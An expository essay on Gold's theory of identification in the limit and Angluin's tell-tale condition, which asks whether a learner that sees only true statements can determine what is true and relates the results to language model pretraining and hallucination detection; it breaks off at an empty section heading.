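# Learning truth from true statements alone: what identification in the limit allows and forbids

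## A learner that sees only true statements

Inductive inference is the study of how a learner can get from examples to a general rule that covers them. One branch goes back to a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold and deals with a learner that receives an endless series of examples, one at a time. The learner sees only correct examples and gets no feedback on its guesses. Gold asked which rules a learner could eventually find under these conditions. The same question applies to truth. If a learner reads true statements forever and never sees one labelled "false", can it work out which statements are true, including those it has not read yet?

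Gold studied grammar, motivated by a puzzle about children. They hear many grammatical sentences but few ungrammatical ones identified as such, yet they still learn to speak. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, gives students the example of a child who will probably hear "don't tickle me", but hardly ever "don't giggle me" with some sign that it is not English. Whether children really learn without correction is now disputed. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites Marcus (1993) for the view that they do, and Chouinard and Clark (2003) for evidence that parents supply negative examples.

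The mathematics does not depend on how that dispute ends, because it applies to any learner in the same position. Language models are close to that position, since they first learn from huge quantities of unlabelled writing. Gold proved that for many sets of possibilities, correct examples alone are not enough to identify the right one. If the same holds for truth, then examples of true statements are not enough to determine what is true, and anyone who wants a truthful AI system has to look for something else that can, either in the system's starting assumptions or in another kind of evidence.

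### The guessing game

Shafer introduces the model with a game. A teacher has a set of whole numbers in mind and reveals its members one by one, and after each the learner guesses the whole set. On hearing 6, the learner might guess that the set contains only 6. On hearing 18, it switches to all multiples of 6. It keeps that guess after 60, but 14 is not a multiple of 6, so it switches to the even numbers, which 1002 also fits. The teacher never confirms or rejects a guess, so the learner can discover a mistake only when a later number falls outside its guess, as 14 did.

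To make this a game about truth, we replace the numbers with statements. A *statement* is a string of symbols that is either true or false. A *world* is one candidate for how things are, represented by the set of statements true in it. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate worlds, L1, L2, L3 and so on, called the *family*. It knows that the actual world is on the list but not where. The *truth set*, K, is the set of statements true in the actual world. Mathematicians in this field mostly write "string" or "word" for a statement and "language" for a world, a habit that comes from Gold's interest in grammar. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) uses the reading in terms of worlds and statements to study whether a program could detect a language model's false outputs.

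For any statement and any world on the list, the learner can check whether the statement is true in that world. It cannot check whether the statement is true in K, because it does not know which entry on the list is K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) stress this restriction in *Language Generation in the Limit*.

The learner's evidence is a *text*, an endless sequence that contains every statement in K at least once and nothing outside K. The statements may come in any order and may repeat, and any particular truth may appear very late. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, adds that the steps need not be evenly spaced in time. For a child, two steps may be less than a second apart, while another two may be separated by a nap. Requiring every truth to appear eventually is fair to the learner, who would have no way of knowing that a statement belonged to K if a teacher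 withheld it forever. An *informant* is a richer source because it contains every statement, true or false, with its correct label. A text has the problem that *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) calls "one-sidedness", in which positive evidence accumulates but explicit correction never arrives.

In this theory, a learner is any rule that turns the finite part of the text seen so far into a guess. The basic definition does not limit its memory or computing time, but the learner must succeed on every text for every world in the family, including texts that an adversary has ordered to mislead it. Learnability is a property of families rather than single worlds because the difficulty lies in telling worlds apart. As Johnson points out in correcting several misreadings of Gold, a rule that always gives the same answer "learns" the world it names from the first step, however complicated that world may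 be.

### Success without a signal

A learner achieves *identification in the limit* if, after finitely many changes of mind, it settles for good on a correct description of the truth set. In symbols, let i_t be the position on the list that the learner guesses at step t. Then there must be some step t\* such that L_{i_t} = K for every t ≥ t\*. (If the same world stands on the list twice, either entry will do.)

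The learner need not know that t\* has passed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with only two candidates, which can be restated in terms of truth. In world A every statement is true, and in world B only statements with an even number of characters are true. A learner that guesses B until it sees a statement of odd length, and A from then on, succeeds in both worlds. But if the actual world is B, the learner is right from the start and never finds out, because the next statement could always have odd length. There is also no number of examples, fixed in advance, after which its guess must be right. An adversary can present that many statements of even length, wait for the guess, and then reveal that the actual world is the one the learner didn't guess.

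The odd-length statement in this example is a *tell-tale* for world A. In general, a tell-tale for a world W is a finite set of statements that are all true in W, but not all true in any world in the family whose truth set is a proper subset of W's. Once the learner has seen a tell-tale for A, no world in the family with a truth set strictly inside A's fits what it has read.

The definition counts a learner as successful even if it cannot recognise its success. If the learner also had to announce when it was right, even the family of A and B would defeat it, since in world B no moment for the announcement would be safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) defends the weaker standard with the example of an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time. She conjectures that all ravens are black and keeps to this unless she finds one that is not. Whatever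 the ravens are like, she ends up with the right answer about those she observes, though she may never be certain of it. A sceptic who refuses to generalise never gives the right answer if all the ravens are black. The entry quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has arrived at the answer. The definition therefore guarantees a property of the method over its whole history, and someone who consults the learner on a given day cannot tell whether t\* has passed.

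### Identifying, producing and judging

Knowing the truth could mean being able to describe all of it, to state new pieces of it, or to tell whether someone else's statement is true. The theory treats these abilities as separate tasks, although people usually don't distinguish them in conversation. A theorem about one task need not hold for another.

Identification requires the learner to describe the whole of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan study another task, *generation in the limit*. From some point on, every statement the learner produces must be true and must not yet have appeared in the text. They assume that every world contains infinitely many truths, because a generator would otherwise run out. Karbasi and colleagues study judging, in which the learner also faces a set G of statements, such as everything that some language model might output, and can inspect it one statement at a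 time. From some point on, the learner must answer correctly whether all of G is true. Karbasi and colleagues call any output outside K a *hallucination*, while work on language models usually reserves the word for plausible false statements. In all three tasks, the learner gets no feedback on its answers.

A person can produce truths forever (1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on) without knowing what else is true. *Why Code, Why Now* contrasts generation, which only has to stay inside some infinite safe part of K, with identification, which requires the complete boundary between K and everything else. Generation therefore raises a question of *breadth*, or how much of the truth set a generator can produce. A judge doesn't have to produce any statements, but it must rule on every statement it receives, including uncertain ones that a generator could skip.

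A small example lets us compare the tasks. Take an endless list of statements s1, s2, s3, and so on. In world W0 all of them are true. In world W1 all are true except s1, in W2 all except s2, and in general Wn makes only sn false. This is the *one-falsehood family*. (Shafer sets it for students in the form of sets of numbers, once without W0 and once with it.) For example, let sn be the statement that raven number n is black, in an endless row of ravens. Either every raven is black or exactly one is not. An ornithologist who inspects each bird has the equivalent of an informant, since she will eventually reach the non-black raven if there is one. A learner with a text has only a list of the black ravens in some arbitrary order. A non-black raven never appears on it, so the learner can never tell whether a raven that hasn't appeared yet is non-black or will be listed later.

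On this family, a learner identifies the actual world if, from some point on, it names that world, whether W0 or one of the Wn. It generates if, from some point on, it produces at every step a true statement from the list that has not yet appeared in the text. It judges if, for any collection of these statements, such as s7 alone or all the even-numbered ones, it answers correctly from some point on whether every statement in the collection is true.

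### How far pretraining resembles a text

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model to better predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result, before any training on feedback about its answers, is a *base model*. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), it approximates the distribution of language in the training text. OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), points out that no statement in this text has a true-or-false label and that the model gets "only positive examples of fluent language".

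Training data resembles a text in that no sentence is labelled true or false. If one page has the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and another has it with "Sydney", training makes both sentences more probable. The model is corrected at every token, but the correction depends on what the writer wrote and not on the facts. Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, had already argued in statistical terms that the standard set-up does not identify whether sentences are true or false, so a model cannot condition on their truth when it generates new ones.

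OpenAI's description, however, uses the word "fluent", not "true". A corpus is at best a text for the set of things that people write. Karbasi and colleagues treat it as a text for the set of true statements, a knowingly generous assumption. They deliberately leave out errors in the data and limits on computing power, so that any failure must come from the task itself. This is a good argument for simplifications that favour the learner, but it does not cover the features of the model that work against the learner, above all the requirement that it succeed on every text, whatever its order. Johnson objected to the use of Gold's theorem in psychology on similar grounds, arguing that there may be bizarre sequences of sentences that would fool any learner, but no child grows up hearing them. Recent work shows a similar unease. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*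 (2026), for example, starts from the observation that real language models seem much more powerful than the sweeping negative results suggest.

How much of the theory carries over thus depends on how a corpus differs from a text. The most obvious difference is that a corpus contains falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues write that a training corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths", and Gold, as Johnson notes, did not consider such data. Can a learner still sort truths from errors when both appear in the same form? A corpus does include some statements that other statements are false ("it is a myth that ..."), but nothing guarantees that these are themselves true. Can a learner still use them in place of an informant's labels?

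A corpus is also finite. Johnson cites an estimate that a child has acquired its language after about 4,280,000 sentences, but identification in the limit may take any finite amount of time. What can be guaranteed about a learner after a given number of examples, and what errors should we expect from it by then?

It may also matter who chose the examples. In Gold's model, it makes no difference whether a statement has appeared once or a million times. Shafer contrasts this with a woman who lunches with a colleague every day, sees him order pasta or soup but never salad, and sensibly concludes that he is unlikely to order salad tomorrow. Writers have reasons for repeating some things and leaving others out, so the absence of a statement may be evidence against it. Random selection alone may not be enough to make absence informative, since Karbasi and colleagues report that their results carry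 over to examples drawn from a probability distribution.

Finally, a corpus omits most truths, whereas a text eventually contains every one. Nobody has written down the colour of every raven or published everyone's birthday, for example. What can a learner conclude about a truth it will never see, and if it can conclude nothing, can it recognise that?

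## Gold's theorem: why examples of truth cannot rule out a guess that is too broad

If every world in the family contains only finitely many truths, the learner can guess at each step that the true statements are exactly the ones it has read so far. A text eventually presents every truth, so at some step the last new one appears, and from then on the guess is right and never changes. This method identifies the family of all finite sets of statements, even though the family is infinite and the learner doesn't know how large the truth set is.

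Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify a family from text if the family contains every finite set of statements and at least one infinite set. Mathematicians call such a family *superfinite*. The theorem holds even for learners with unlimited memory and computing time.

### The adversary's game

Let K∞ be the infinite set, and number its statements a1, a2, a3 and so on. The proof takes an arbitrary learner and lets an adversary write the text. Johnson describes the adversary's strategy as one of waiting for the learner to settle and then enlarging the set:

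1. The adversary presents a1 over and over. The rules allow repetition, so this is a text for the world in which a1 is the only truth. That world is in the family, and a successful learner must at some point guess {a1}.
2. Once the learner has made that guess, the adversary adds a2 and alternates between a1 and a2 until the learner guesses {a1, a2}.
3. The adversary adds a3 and continues in the same way, each time waiting until the learner guesses exactly the set presented so far.

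If one of these waits never ends, the adversary has written a text for a finite world, and the learner never settles on that world. If every wait ends, every statement in K∞ eventually appears, so the adversary has written a text for K∞. But the learner has then wrongly guessed a finite set infinitely many times. In both cases, the learner fails on a text for some world in the family.

Johnson points out that a learner is a fixed rule, which determines the text that defeats it, so the adversary does not need to see the learner's guesses. He also shows that the sets need not be finite. The same argument works for any family with an endless chain of worlds, each containing all the truths of the one before and some more, plus one world that contains exactly the truths in the chain. We could add all the truths of arithmetic to every set in the game, and the adversary would still win, provided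 that it eventually presented every truth.

### One possible falsehood

A world with only three truths is implausible. The one-falsehood family has no such worlds, since each Wn lacks only the statement sn. It has no endless chain either, because W3 and W7, for example, each contain a truth that the other lacks. Gold's theorem therefore does not cover this family directly, but the adversary's method still works. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) shows this for an equivalent family of sets of integers.

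The adversary starts with s2, s3, s4 and so on, leaving out s1. If it continued forever, it would produce a text for W1, so the learner must eventually guess W1. The adversary then presents s1, chooses a statement it has not yet presented, say s50, and goes through the rest of the list without it until the learner guesses W50. Then it presents s50 and holds back another statement. If the learner never guesses the world that matches the missing statement, it fails in that world. If the learner always does, every statement eventually appears and the actual world is W0, but the learner has wrongly called some statement false infinitely many times.

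Suppose instead that after reading the first million statements, the learner will guess W0 whatever else it reads from the list. The adversary can then leave out statement 1,000,001 and present all the others. This is a text for the world in which only that statement is false. Every statement in the text is also true in W0, so nothing in it contradicts the learner's guess, and the learner stays wrong forever.

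The difficulty arises because no true statement can contradict a guess that includes all the truths and some falsehoods as well. If a guess leaves out a truth, the text will eventually present that truth and contradict the guess. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) calls a guess that is too broad "overgeneralized" and notes that a learner cannot detect it from text. Having infinitely many candidate worlds does not by itself cause the difficulty. Johnson gives the example of an infinite family in which no two worlds share a statement, so the first statement identifies the true world.

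One remedy is to guess the smallest world that fits the evidence, a policy known as the subset principle. Lange and colleagues remark that this is harder to do than to state. After any finite number of statements from the one-falsehood family, infinitely many of the Wn still fit, and none of them is smaller than another. Among these, the learner could choose the one whose missing statement comes first on the list. This works in every Wn, because all the statements before sn eventually appear and sn never does. It fails in W0, where every statement eventually appears, so the learner keeps changing its guess forever.

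Without W0, the family is identifiable. An ornithologist who knows that exactly one raven is not black can find out which one from a list of the black ones. W0 on its own is also identifiable, since a learner can always guess it. But no learner can identify the family with W0 included. This is an instance of a general fact that *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) points out, that two families can each be trivially identifiable while their union is not identifiable.

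Charikar and colleagues also study learners that may give several guesses at once. Two guesses are enough here if the learner always names W0 and the world that lacks the first statement not yet seen, because one of the two is right from some point on. But the two guesses don't show whether any statement is false, which is what we wanted to know. If up to two statements may be false, the learner needs three guesses. For some families, no fixed number is enough.

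### Locking sequences

The argument about the stubborn learner assumed that nothing further from W0 would change its guess. A learner might instead settle on W0 when it reads one text but might still abandon it on another. However, Lenore and Manuel Blum proved in 1975 that for every world W a learner identifies, there is some finite sequence of W's truths after which no further truths from W will change its guess.

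M(σ) denotes the world that learner M guesses after reading the finite sequence σ, and στ denotes σ followed by the sequence τ. A *locking sequence* for M and a world W is a finite sequence σ of statements true in W such that M(σ) = W, and M(στ) = W for every finite sequence τ of statements true in W.

To see why one must exist, suppose that W had none. Then, whatever truths of W the learner had read, either its guess would already be wrong or an adversary could find further truths of W that led it to a wrong guess. The adversary could present any such truths, add the first truth of W that had not yet appeared, and repeat. This would produce a text for W on which the learner was wrong infinitely often, so it would not identify W after all. According to *Learning Languages with Decidable Hypotheses* (2020), the result also holds for learners that keep switching between different correct descriptions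 of the same world.

The proof of Gold's theorem now takes only a few lines. Alves (2021), in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*, credits this argument to Niyogi's presentation of the Blums' work. A learner that identifies K∞ has a locking sequence for it. The statements in that sequence form a finite set F, which is itself a world in the family. A text for F can begin with the locking sequence and then repeat the statements in F forever. Every statement in this text also belongs to K∞, so the learner keeps guessing K∞ instead of F.

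In the one-falsehood family, a locking sequence for W0 contains only finitely many statements, so it omits some sn. The adversary can present that sequence and continue with the rest of Wn, and the learner will keep guessing W0. Any learner that succeeds in W0 therefore fails in some Wn. In a family that a learner identifies, the statements in a locking sequence for W form a tell-tale for W.

### What labels change

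An informant removes the difficulty. The learner goes down its list of worlds and guesses the first one that agrees with every label so far, a method Gold called identification by enumeration. Suppose K first appears at position z. Each of the z − 1 worlds before it disagrees with K about at least one statement. The informant eventually presents that statement with its label, which rules out that world. No label rules out K, so after finitely many steps K is the first world left, and the learner has changed its mind at most z − 1 times. The method works for every family of worlds that the learner can list, provided it can check whether a given statement is true in a given world.

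For the one-falsehood family, the learner guesses W0 until the informant labels a statement false. That label rules out W0, which even infinitely many positive examples could not do. If the statement is s7, the learner switches to W7 and stays there.

With a text, the same method fails because a true statement eliminates only the worlds in which it is false. Wherever we put W0 on the list, infinitely many of the Wn come after it. If the actual world is one of these, the learner reaches W0 and stays there.

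### Gold's classification, and when order is evidence

Gold compared these kinds of presentation on a scale of increasingly rich classes of sets, which Johnson sets out in an appendix. The scale starts with the finite sets, followed by a superfinite class and then the regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages, which are defined by increasingly permissive grammars. The *primitive recursive* sets are next. A program can decide membership in such a set using only loops whose length it fixes before they start. For a *recursive* set, some program always decides membership correctly, but it may need loops whose length cannot be fixed in advance. For a *recursively enumerable* set, a program can list the members, but there may be no program that recognises all the non-members.

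How the learner expresses its guess also matters. It may give a program that tests whether any statement is true, or one that only lists the true statements. Gold's learners, unlike those in the proofs above, had to be computable.

| What the learner receives | Richest class it can identify | Next class, which it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Text in any order, or in an order that some program computes | finite | superfinite |
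| Text from a primitive recursive program, guesses given as testing programs | finite | superfinite |
| Informant | primitive recursive | recursive |
| Text from a primitive recursive program, guesses given as listing programs | recursively enumerable | none on the scale |

In the last row, a learner that sees only true statements gets further than one with an informant, because it can identify the program that writes the text instead of working out the truth set directly. Primitive recursive programs always halt, and a computer can list them all. The learner guesses the first program on the list whose output matches the text so far, item by item. Any program whose output differs from the text is eventually ruled out, so the learner settles on one that reproduces the entire text. That program lists exactly the truths, so it is a correct description of K. It may not provide a way to test whether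 a statement is true, so the result does not extend to learners that must supply a testing program.

The order of the examples serves as negative evidence. Suppose we know that the author of a text goes through the one-falsehood family in numerical order and skips only false statements. When s8 follows s6, we know that s7 is false. In Gold's result the learner knows much less about the author, only that the text comes from some program of the restricted kind. Johnson sees no interesting psychological interpretation of this case, and people do not write by following primitive recursive programs that a reader could look up. Still, the result shows that the theorem depends on the learner knowing nothing useful about how its examples were chosen and ordered.

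### What the theorem shows about children

The psycholinguist Levelt recalled that linguists and psycholinguists at first ignored Gold's paper completely. When they did notice it, it had what one psychologist, quoted by Johnson, called a "chilling effect". Nativists, who hold that children are born with knowledge specific to language, found support in it. *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition* sets out their argument: children learn either by general-purpose methods or with strong built-in biases about the form of a grammar; no general-purpose method could learn a natural language from what children hear; children do learn one, so they must have the biases. Gold's theorem seems to justify the claim about general-purpose methods, since a child who considered every possible grammar would face a superfinite family.

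Some of the best-known replies fail. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children predict what they will hear and treat failed predictions as evidence against their rules. The philosopher Fiona Cowie proposed that children have general preferences, such as one for more general hypotheses. Johnson answers that a child who does these things is still a learner, and the theorem covers all learners. For example, a learner might give up W0 whenever some statement near the top of the list has been missing for 1,000 steps. The adversary can withhold one statement after another for longer than that, making the learner give up W0 repeatedly.

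Other critics objected that Gold's learner hears strings of words without their meaning or context. Johnson replies that an example may contain as much information as we like, including a description of the situation in which someone said it. Such additions can help only if the broader world no longer contains every example from the narrower one, additions included. According to *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026), Peng and colleagues made languages of every level of grammatical complexity identifiable by attaching to each string a record of the steps by which a machine accepts it. But *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* points out that these records depend on access to the machine that defines the language.

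Johnson's own objection is that the nativist argument uses "learnable" in two senses. Gold's sense requires exact success on every text, however strange, but allows any finite amount of time. In the everyday sense, a language is learnable if almost any normal child in almost any normal surroundings acquires it, or something close enough to it, between the ages of one and five. The everyday sense is stricter about time but more lenient about texts and accuracy, so neither sense implies the other. Children are known to learn languages in the everyday sense, but the theorem concerns Gold's. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but has never hindered calculator manufacturers. Gold's theorem also has no bearing on whether a restriction on the child's guesses, if there is one, must be innate.

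The dispute continues despite these clarifications. *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2024) still cites Gold for the strong claim that what children hear is too poor to learn from, and describes the theorem as if it showed that single grammars are unlearnable, when it applies only to families. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats the theorem as a result about one formal model, whose strong assumptions are very unlikely to hold when people actually acquire a language. Scholz corrected the psychologist Brian MacWhinney for the opposite mistake. He had written that children could acquire finite-state grammars from positive evidence, but those grammars cover every finite language and some infinite ones, so the theorem rules out identifying the whole class from such evidence.

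Alves examines how much Gold's theorem depends on the demand for exact success. He introduces a distance between worlds and requires only that the distance between the guess and the truth shrink towards zero. He proves that if a family is learnable in this sense, then in any chain of its worlds that grows towards an infinite world K∞ in the family, the distance to K∞ must also shrink to zero. If any two different worlds are at distance 1, the distance cannot shrink, and Gold's theorem follows. Alves also constructs a distance that makes a superfinite family learnable, in which a finite set is closer to K∞ the more statements it shares with it. But a learner that only memorises what it has read then approaches K∞ without predicting any truth it has not seen. Alves considers this way of measuring distance irrelevant to how people acquire language and concludes that Gold's result keeps most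 of its significance for cognitive science. His approach answers only part of Johnson's objection, since it still requires success on every text.

The one-falsehood family allows a more useful kind of approximation. Suppose a mistake about sn counts as an error of size 1/n, so that mistakes further down the list matter less. The learner that always guesses the first missing statement to be false now succeeds everywhere. In each Wn it ends up exactly right. In W0 it always calls some true statement false, but that statement lies further and further down the list, so the error shrinks towards zero. But for ravens numbered in an arbitrary order, there is no reason a mistake about the millionth should matter less than one about the first.

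## Angluin's condition: which families of worlds can be identified

Gold's theorem did not cover the one-falsehood family, which needed a separate adversary argument. Dana Angluin's *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data* (1980) replaced such case-by-case arguments with a single condition on tell-tales. A finite set T ⊆ L is a tell-tale for the world L if no L′ in the family satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

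Suppose a learner guesses L only after all of its tell-tale T has appeared in the text. If L is still wrong, the truth set K can't lie strictly inside L, because K contains T. So K contains some truth that L lacks, which will eventually appear in the text and allow the learner to reject L.

In the one-falsehood family, only W0 has no tell-tale. Any finite set of W0's truths omits some sn, so the whole set is also true in Wn, which lies strictly inside W0. For every other world Wn, any finite set of its truths is a tell-tale, because no world in the family lies strictly inside Wn.

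Angluin considered families for which a program can check whether any given statement is true in any given world. A computable learner can identify such a family from text if and only if some program, given any world's position on the list of worlds, outputs the members of a tell-tale for that world. The program does not have to indicate when it has output them all. *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* (2026) restates this theorem and adds that no learner, computable or not, succeeds unless every world has a tell-tale. Karbasi and colleagues connect judging a language model's outputs to the same condition.

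### A family that meets the condition

In world Li, a bus runs every i days, starting on day i. Let statement n be "the bus runs on day n". Statement n is then true in Li exactly when n is a multiple of i.

The single statement i is a tell-tale for Li. If Lj contains i, then i is a multiple of j, so every multiple of i is also a multiple of j, and Lj contains all of Li. Therefore, no world that contains i is a proper subset of Li.

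A learner can always guess the world whose number is the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. Suppose the text begins 12, 18, 30, 42. After 12 the learner guesses L12. The greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, so the learner switches to L6, and 30 and 42 don't change the guess. If the bus runs every six days, this guess is correct and will never change. A bus that runs every two days will eventually produce a number such as 20, and the guess will then drop to L2.

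The greatest common divisor is always a multiple of the true i, and every change at least halves it. So if the first example is m times i, the learner changes its answer at most log₂ m times after its first guess. It reaches i by the time statement i appears. Here it reached 6 before seeing statement 6, because 12 and 18 together are also a tell-tale for L6.

The family contains an infinite descending chain of worlds, L1 ⊃ L2 ⊃ L4 ⊃ L8 and so on. Gold's adversary can't use this chain because it needs an endless sequence of worlds that keep growing. Starting from L8, it could move up to L4, L2 and L1, but then it would have to stop.

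These tell-tales are stronger than the theorem requires. Once statement 6 has appeared in the text, every multiple of 6 is true in every world that still fits. Lange and colleagues call a finite set that guarantees all of a world's truths in this way a *characteristic set*. In the one-falsehood family without W0, no world has one. For example, any finite set of W3's truths also fits some other Wn, in which a truth of W3 is false. A learner can still identify this family, but no finite amount of reading guarantees the truth of a statement it hasn't read.

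### The learning procedure

Angluin's general procedure needs only the list of worlds and the program that lists tell-tales. At step n, the learner does the following:

1. It takes the first n worlds on the list and runs the tell-tale program on each for n steps.
2. It keeps the worlds that contain everything in the text so far.
3. Among these, it guesses the first one for which every tell-tale statement listed so far has appeared in the text. If there is none, it makes an arbitrary guess.

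Suppose K first appears at position z. Its tell-tale is finite and contains only truths, so at some step the program has listed all of it and the text has presented all of it. From then on K passes both tests. Only finitely many worlds come before K, and each eventually fails for good. A world that lacks some truth of K fails when the text presents that truth. Any other earlier world contains all of K and more. By Angluin's condition, K cannot contain the whole tell-tale of such a world, so some statement in that tell-tale is false. The text never presents a false statement, so the world fails for good once the program lists that statement. The learner therefore settles on position z.

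The procedure can be slow. The worlds L1, L2, L3 and L6 all fit the statements 12, 18, 30 and 42, but if the program lists only statement i for each Li, the learner must still wait for 6 to appear before guessing L6.

The learner's guesses depend on which statements have appeared and on the number of steps, but not on the order of the statements. Lange and colleagues report that every successful computable learner has an equivalent of this kind. The number of steps matters because it gives the learner time to compute. For some identifiable families, no computable learner succeeds if its guesses depend only on the set of statements it has read.

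### Why every successful learner has tell-tales

The proof of the other direction of the theorem starts with a learner that identifies the family. As the previous section noted, the statements in its locking sequence for a world L form a tell-tale for L. If some L′ in the family contained all of them and were a proper subset of L, a text for L′ could begin with the locking sequence, and the learner would guess L forever and never identify L′.

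If the learner is computable, a program can list such a tell-tale. It starts with one truth of L and searches for further truths of L that would make the learner change its guess. Whenever it finds some, it appends them, adds the next unused truth of L, and searches again. The searches cannot keep succeeding forever, for the same reason that a locking sequence must exist. Eventually one search runs forever without finding anything. The list is then complete, but the program cannot detect this.

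### Tell-tales that no program can list

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, separate two versions of the condition. "Angluin's Condition with Enumeration" requires a program that lists the tell-tales and is both necessary and sufficient. "Angluin's Condition with Existence" requires only that the tell-tales exist, and it is necessary but not sufficient. Angluin proved that in some families every world has a tell-tale but no computable learner succeeds. A learner for such a family cannot compute which statements to wait for before it guesses a broad world.

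The obstacle here is computation rather than evidence. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) note in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* that existence is enough if we ignore computability. They also give an equivalent condition from machine teaching, the study of how teachers should choose examples. A teacher must be able to assign each world a finite set of its truths so that, for any two worlds, at least one of the two sets rules out the other world. For the buses, the teacher can show statement i alone. In the one-falsehood family without W0, the teacher can convey that s7 is false by showing s1 to s6, which rules out W1 to W6.

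The existence of tell-tales also helps computable learners, even if no program can find them. Lange and colleagues report that such a learner can then reach a point after which all its guesses are correct, provided that its guesses may be programs that list the truths and it may switch between different correct programs forever.

A program that can list the statements in each tell-tale may still be unable to determine when a list is complete. Lange and colleagues give an example. For every computer program p, their family has a world in which exactly the statements p0, p1, p2, ... are true. If p halts after m steps, the family also has m smaller worlds, in which the truths stop at p1, p2, ..., pm. A tell-tale for the large world must then include a statement beyond pm. We can list one by writing down p0, running p, and adding p(m+1) if p halts. But no program can determine in general whether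 the list is complete after p0, because that would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops.

A computable learner can identify this family, but it must sometimes guess a world that is too broad. If it never did, we could use it to decide whether any program p halts. We would show it p0, p1, p2 and so on until it guessed a world that contains everything it had read, up to pt, and more, which it must eventually do. That guess would be too broad if the truths stopped at pt, so the family cannot contain a world whose truths stop there. This means that p does not halt at step t or later, and we could find out whether it ever halts by running it for t steps. No program can decide this for every p, so the learner must sometimes accept falsehoods that nothing in the text contradicts, although it will always abandon them eventually.

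### How many families qualify

Checking each world for a tell-tale can be laborious, and Angluin gave a simpler condition that guarantees they all have one. A family has *finite thickness* if every statement is true in only finitely many of its worlds. The bus family has this property. For example, statement 12 is true only in L1, L2, L3, L4, L6 and L12. To build a tell-tale for a world L in such a family, we start with any statement true in L. That statement is true in only finitely many worlds, and for each of them that lies strictly inside L, we add a statement that is true in L but not in that world.

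The one-falsehood family is at the opposite extreme, with each statement true in every world but one. The family of all finite worlds is identifiable but lacks finite thickness, so finite thickness is not necessary for identification. Finite thickness also does not prevent guesses that are too broad, since the family built from halting programs has it.

Finite thickness allows worlds to be combined, up to a fixed number. Suppose up to k buses run on different schedules, and statement n is true when at least one of them runs on day n. A learner can still identify the set of truths for any fixed k. Without a limit on the number of combined worlds, identification can fail. Lange and colleagues take a family that has, for each statement, a world in which only that statement is true, plus one world in which every statement is true. This family has finite thickness, but the unions of finitely many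 of its worlds include every finite set and an infinite one, so by Gold's theorem no learner can identify all of them.

Angluin's best-known positive example is the family of *pattern languages*, which she introduced in 1979. A pattern is a string of fixed letters and variables, such as axbx, where x is a variable. Replacing each x with the same non-empty string gives aaba, abbb, aabbab and so on. In terms of truth, the learner knows that all truths share one template but not which one. A pattern is never longer than the strings it produces, and there are only finitely many patterns of any given length if we ignore the names of the variables. The family therefore has finite thickness.

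If variables may also stand for the empty string, long patterns can produce short strings and this argument fails. Whether the larger family is identifiable remained open for many years, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that it is not identifiable for several alphabet sizes. *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* continues this work for patterns in which certain variables must stand for strings of equal length.

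The regular languages fail the condition, as Gold's theorem already implies, and so do some small subfamilies of them. Angluin examined regular expressions that use only letters, joining and repetition. This family has finite thickness and is identifiable if repetition means one or more times, but it is not identifiable if repetition can also mean zero times and the alphabet has at least two letters.

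Angluin's condition is narrow, but some infinite families meet it, including the pattern languages. Charikar and Pabbaraju therefore go too far when they write that identification is intractable for essentially any interesting family of formal languages and gloss this as any family that is not finite. A family of worlds fails the condition if it contains a world where some generalisation holds throughout and, for every finite set of that world's truths, another world that keeps those truths and differs only by having exceptions elsewhere. Such families arise in very ordinary thinking, since anyone who thinks that a general rule might hold without exception, but might also have an exception in any place not yet examined, is considering one.

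### What several guesses buy

A learner that may give two guesses at once can handle the one-falsehood family, as the previous section described. Charikar and colleagues (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026) proved exactly when k guesses suffice. For two guesses, every world L needs a finite set T of its truths such that each world strictly inside L that contains T has an ordinary tell-tale. For three guesses, those inner worlds need only meet the condition for two, and so on.

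W0 has no ordinary tell-tale, but every world inside it does, so two guesses are enough. If we add the worlds with two falsehoods, the learner needs a third guess, because W7 no longer has a tell-tale either. Any finite set of W7's truths also fits a world in which s7 and some later statement are false.

Their learner makes its first guess much as Angluin's does, taking the first world on the list that fits the text and whose set T has appeared. This guess settles on a world that contains all of K but may be too broad. The learner then repeats the search among later worlds that lie strictly inside the first guess and contain the first guess's T. With k rounds, from some point on, one of the guesses is K at every step.

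Charikar and colleagues also prove that k guesses suffice exactly when the family is a union of k families that are each identifiable with one guess. In the running example, the two families are W0 alone and all the Wn together. A list of k guesses gives no such advantage in ordinary classification, because the learner can test k candidate rules on more labelled data and keep the best one. A learner can't do this with a text, because if its two guesses are W0 and W7 and s7 is false, every further example will fit both.

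The list is still useful to someone who wants true statements. Once K is always among the guesses, any statement that is true in every guess is true. With W0 and Wn as the guesses, the learner can safely assert everything except sn.

### Other evidence, other learners and other goals

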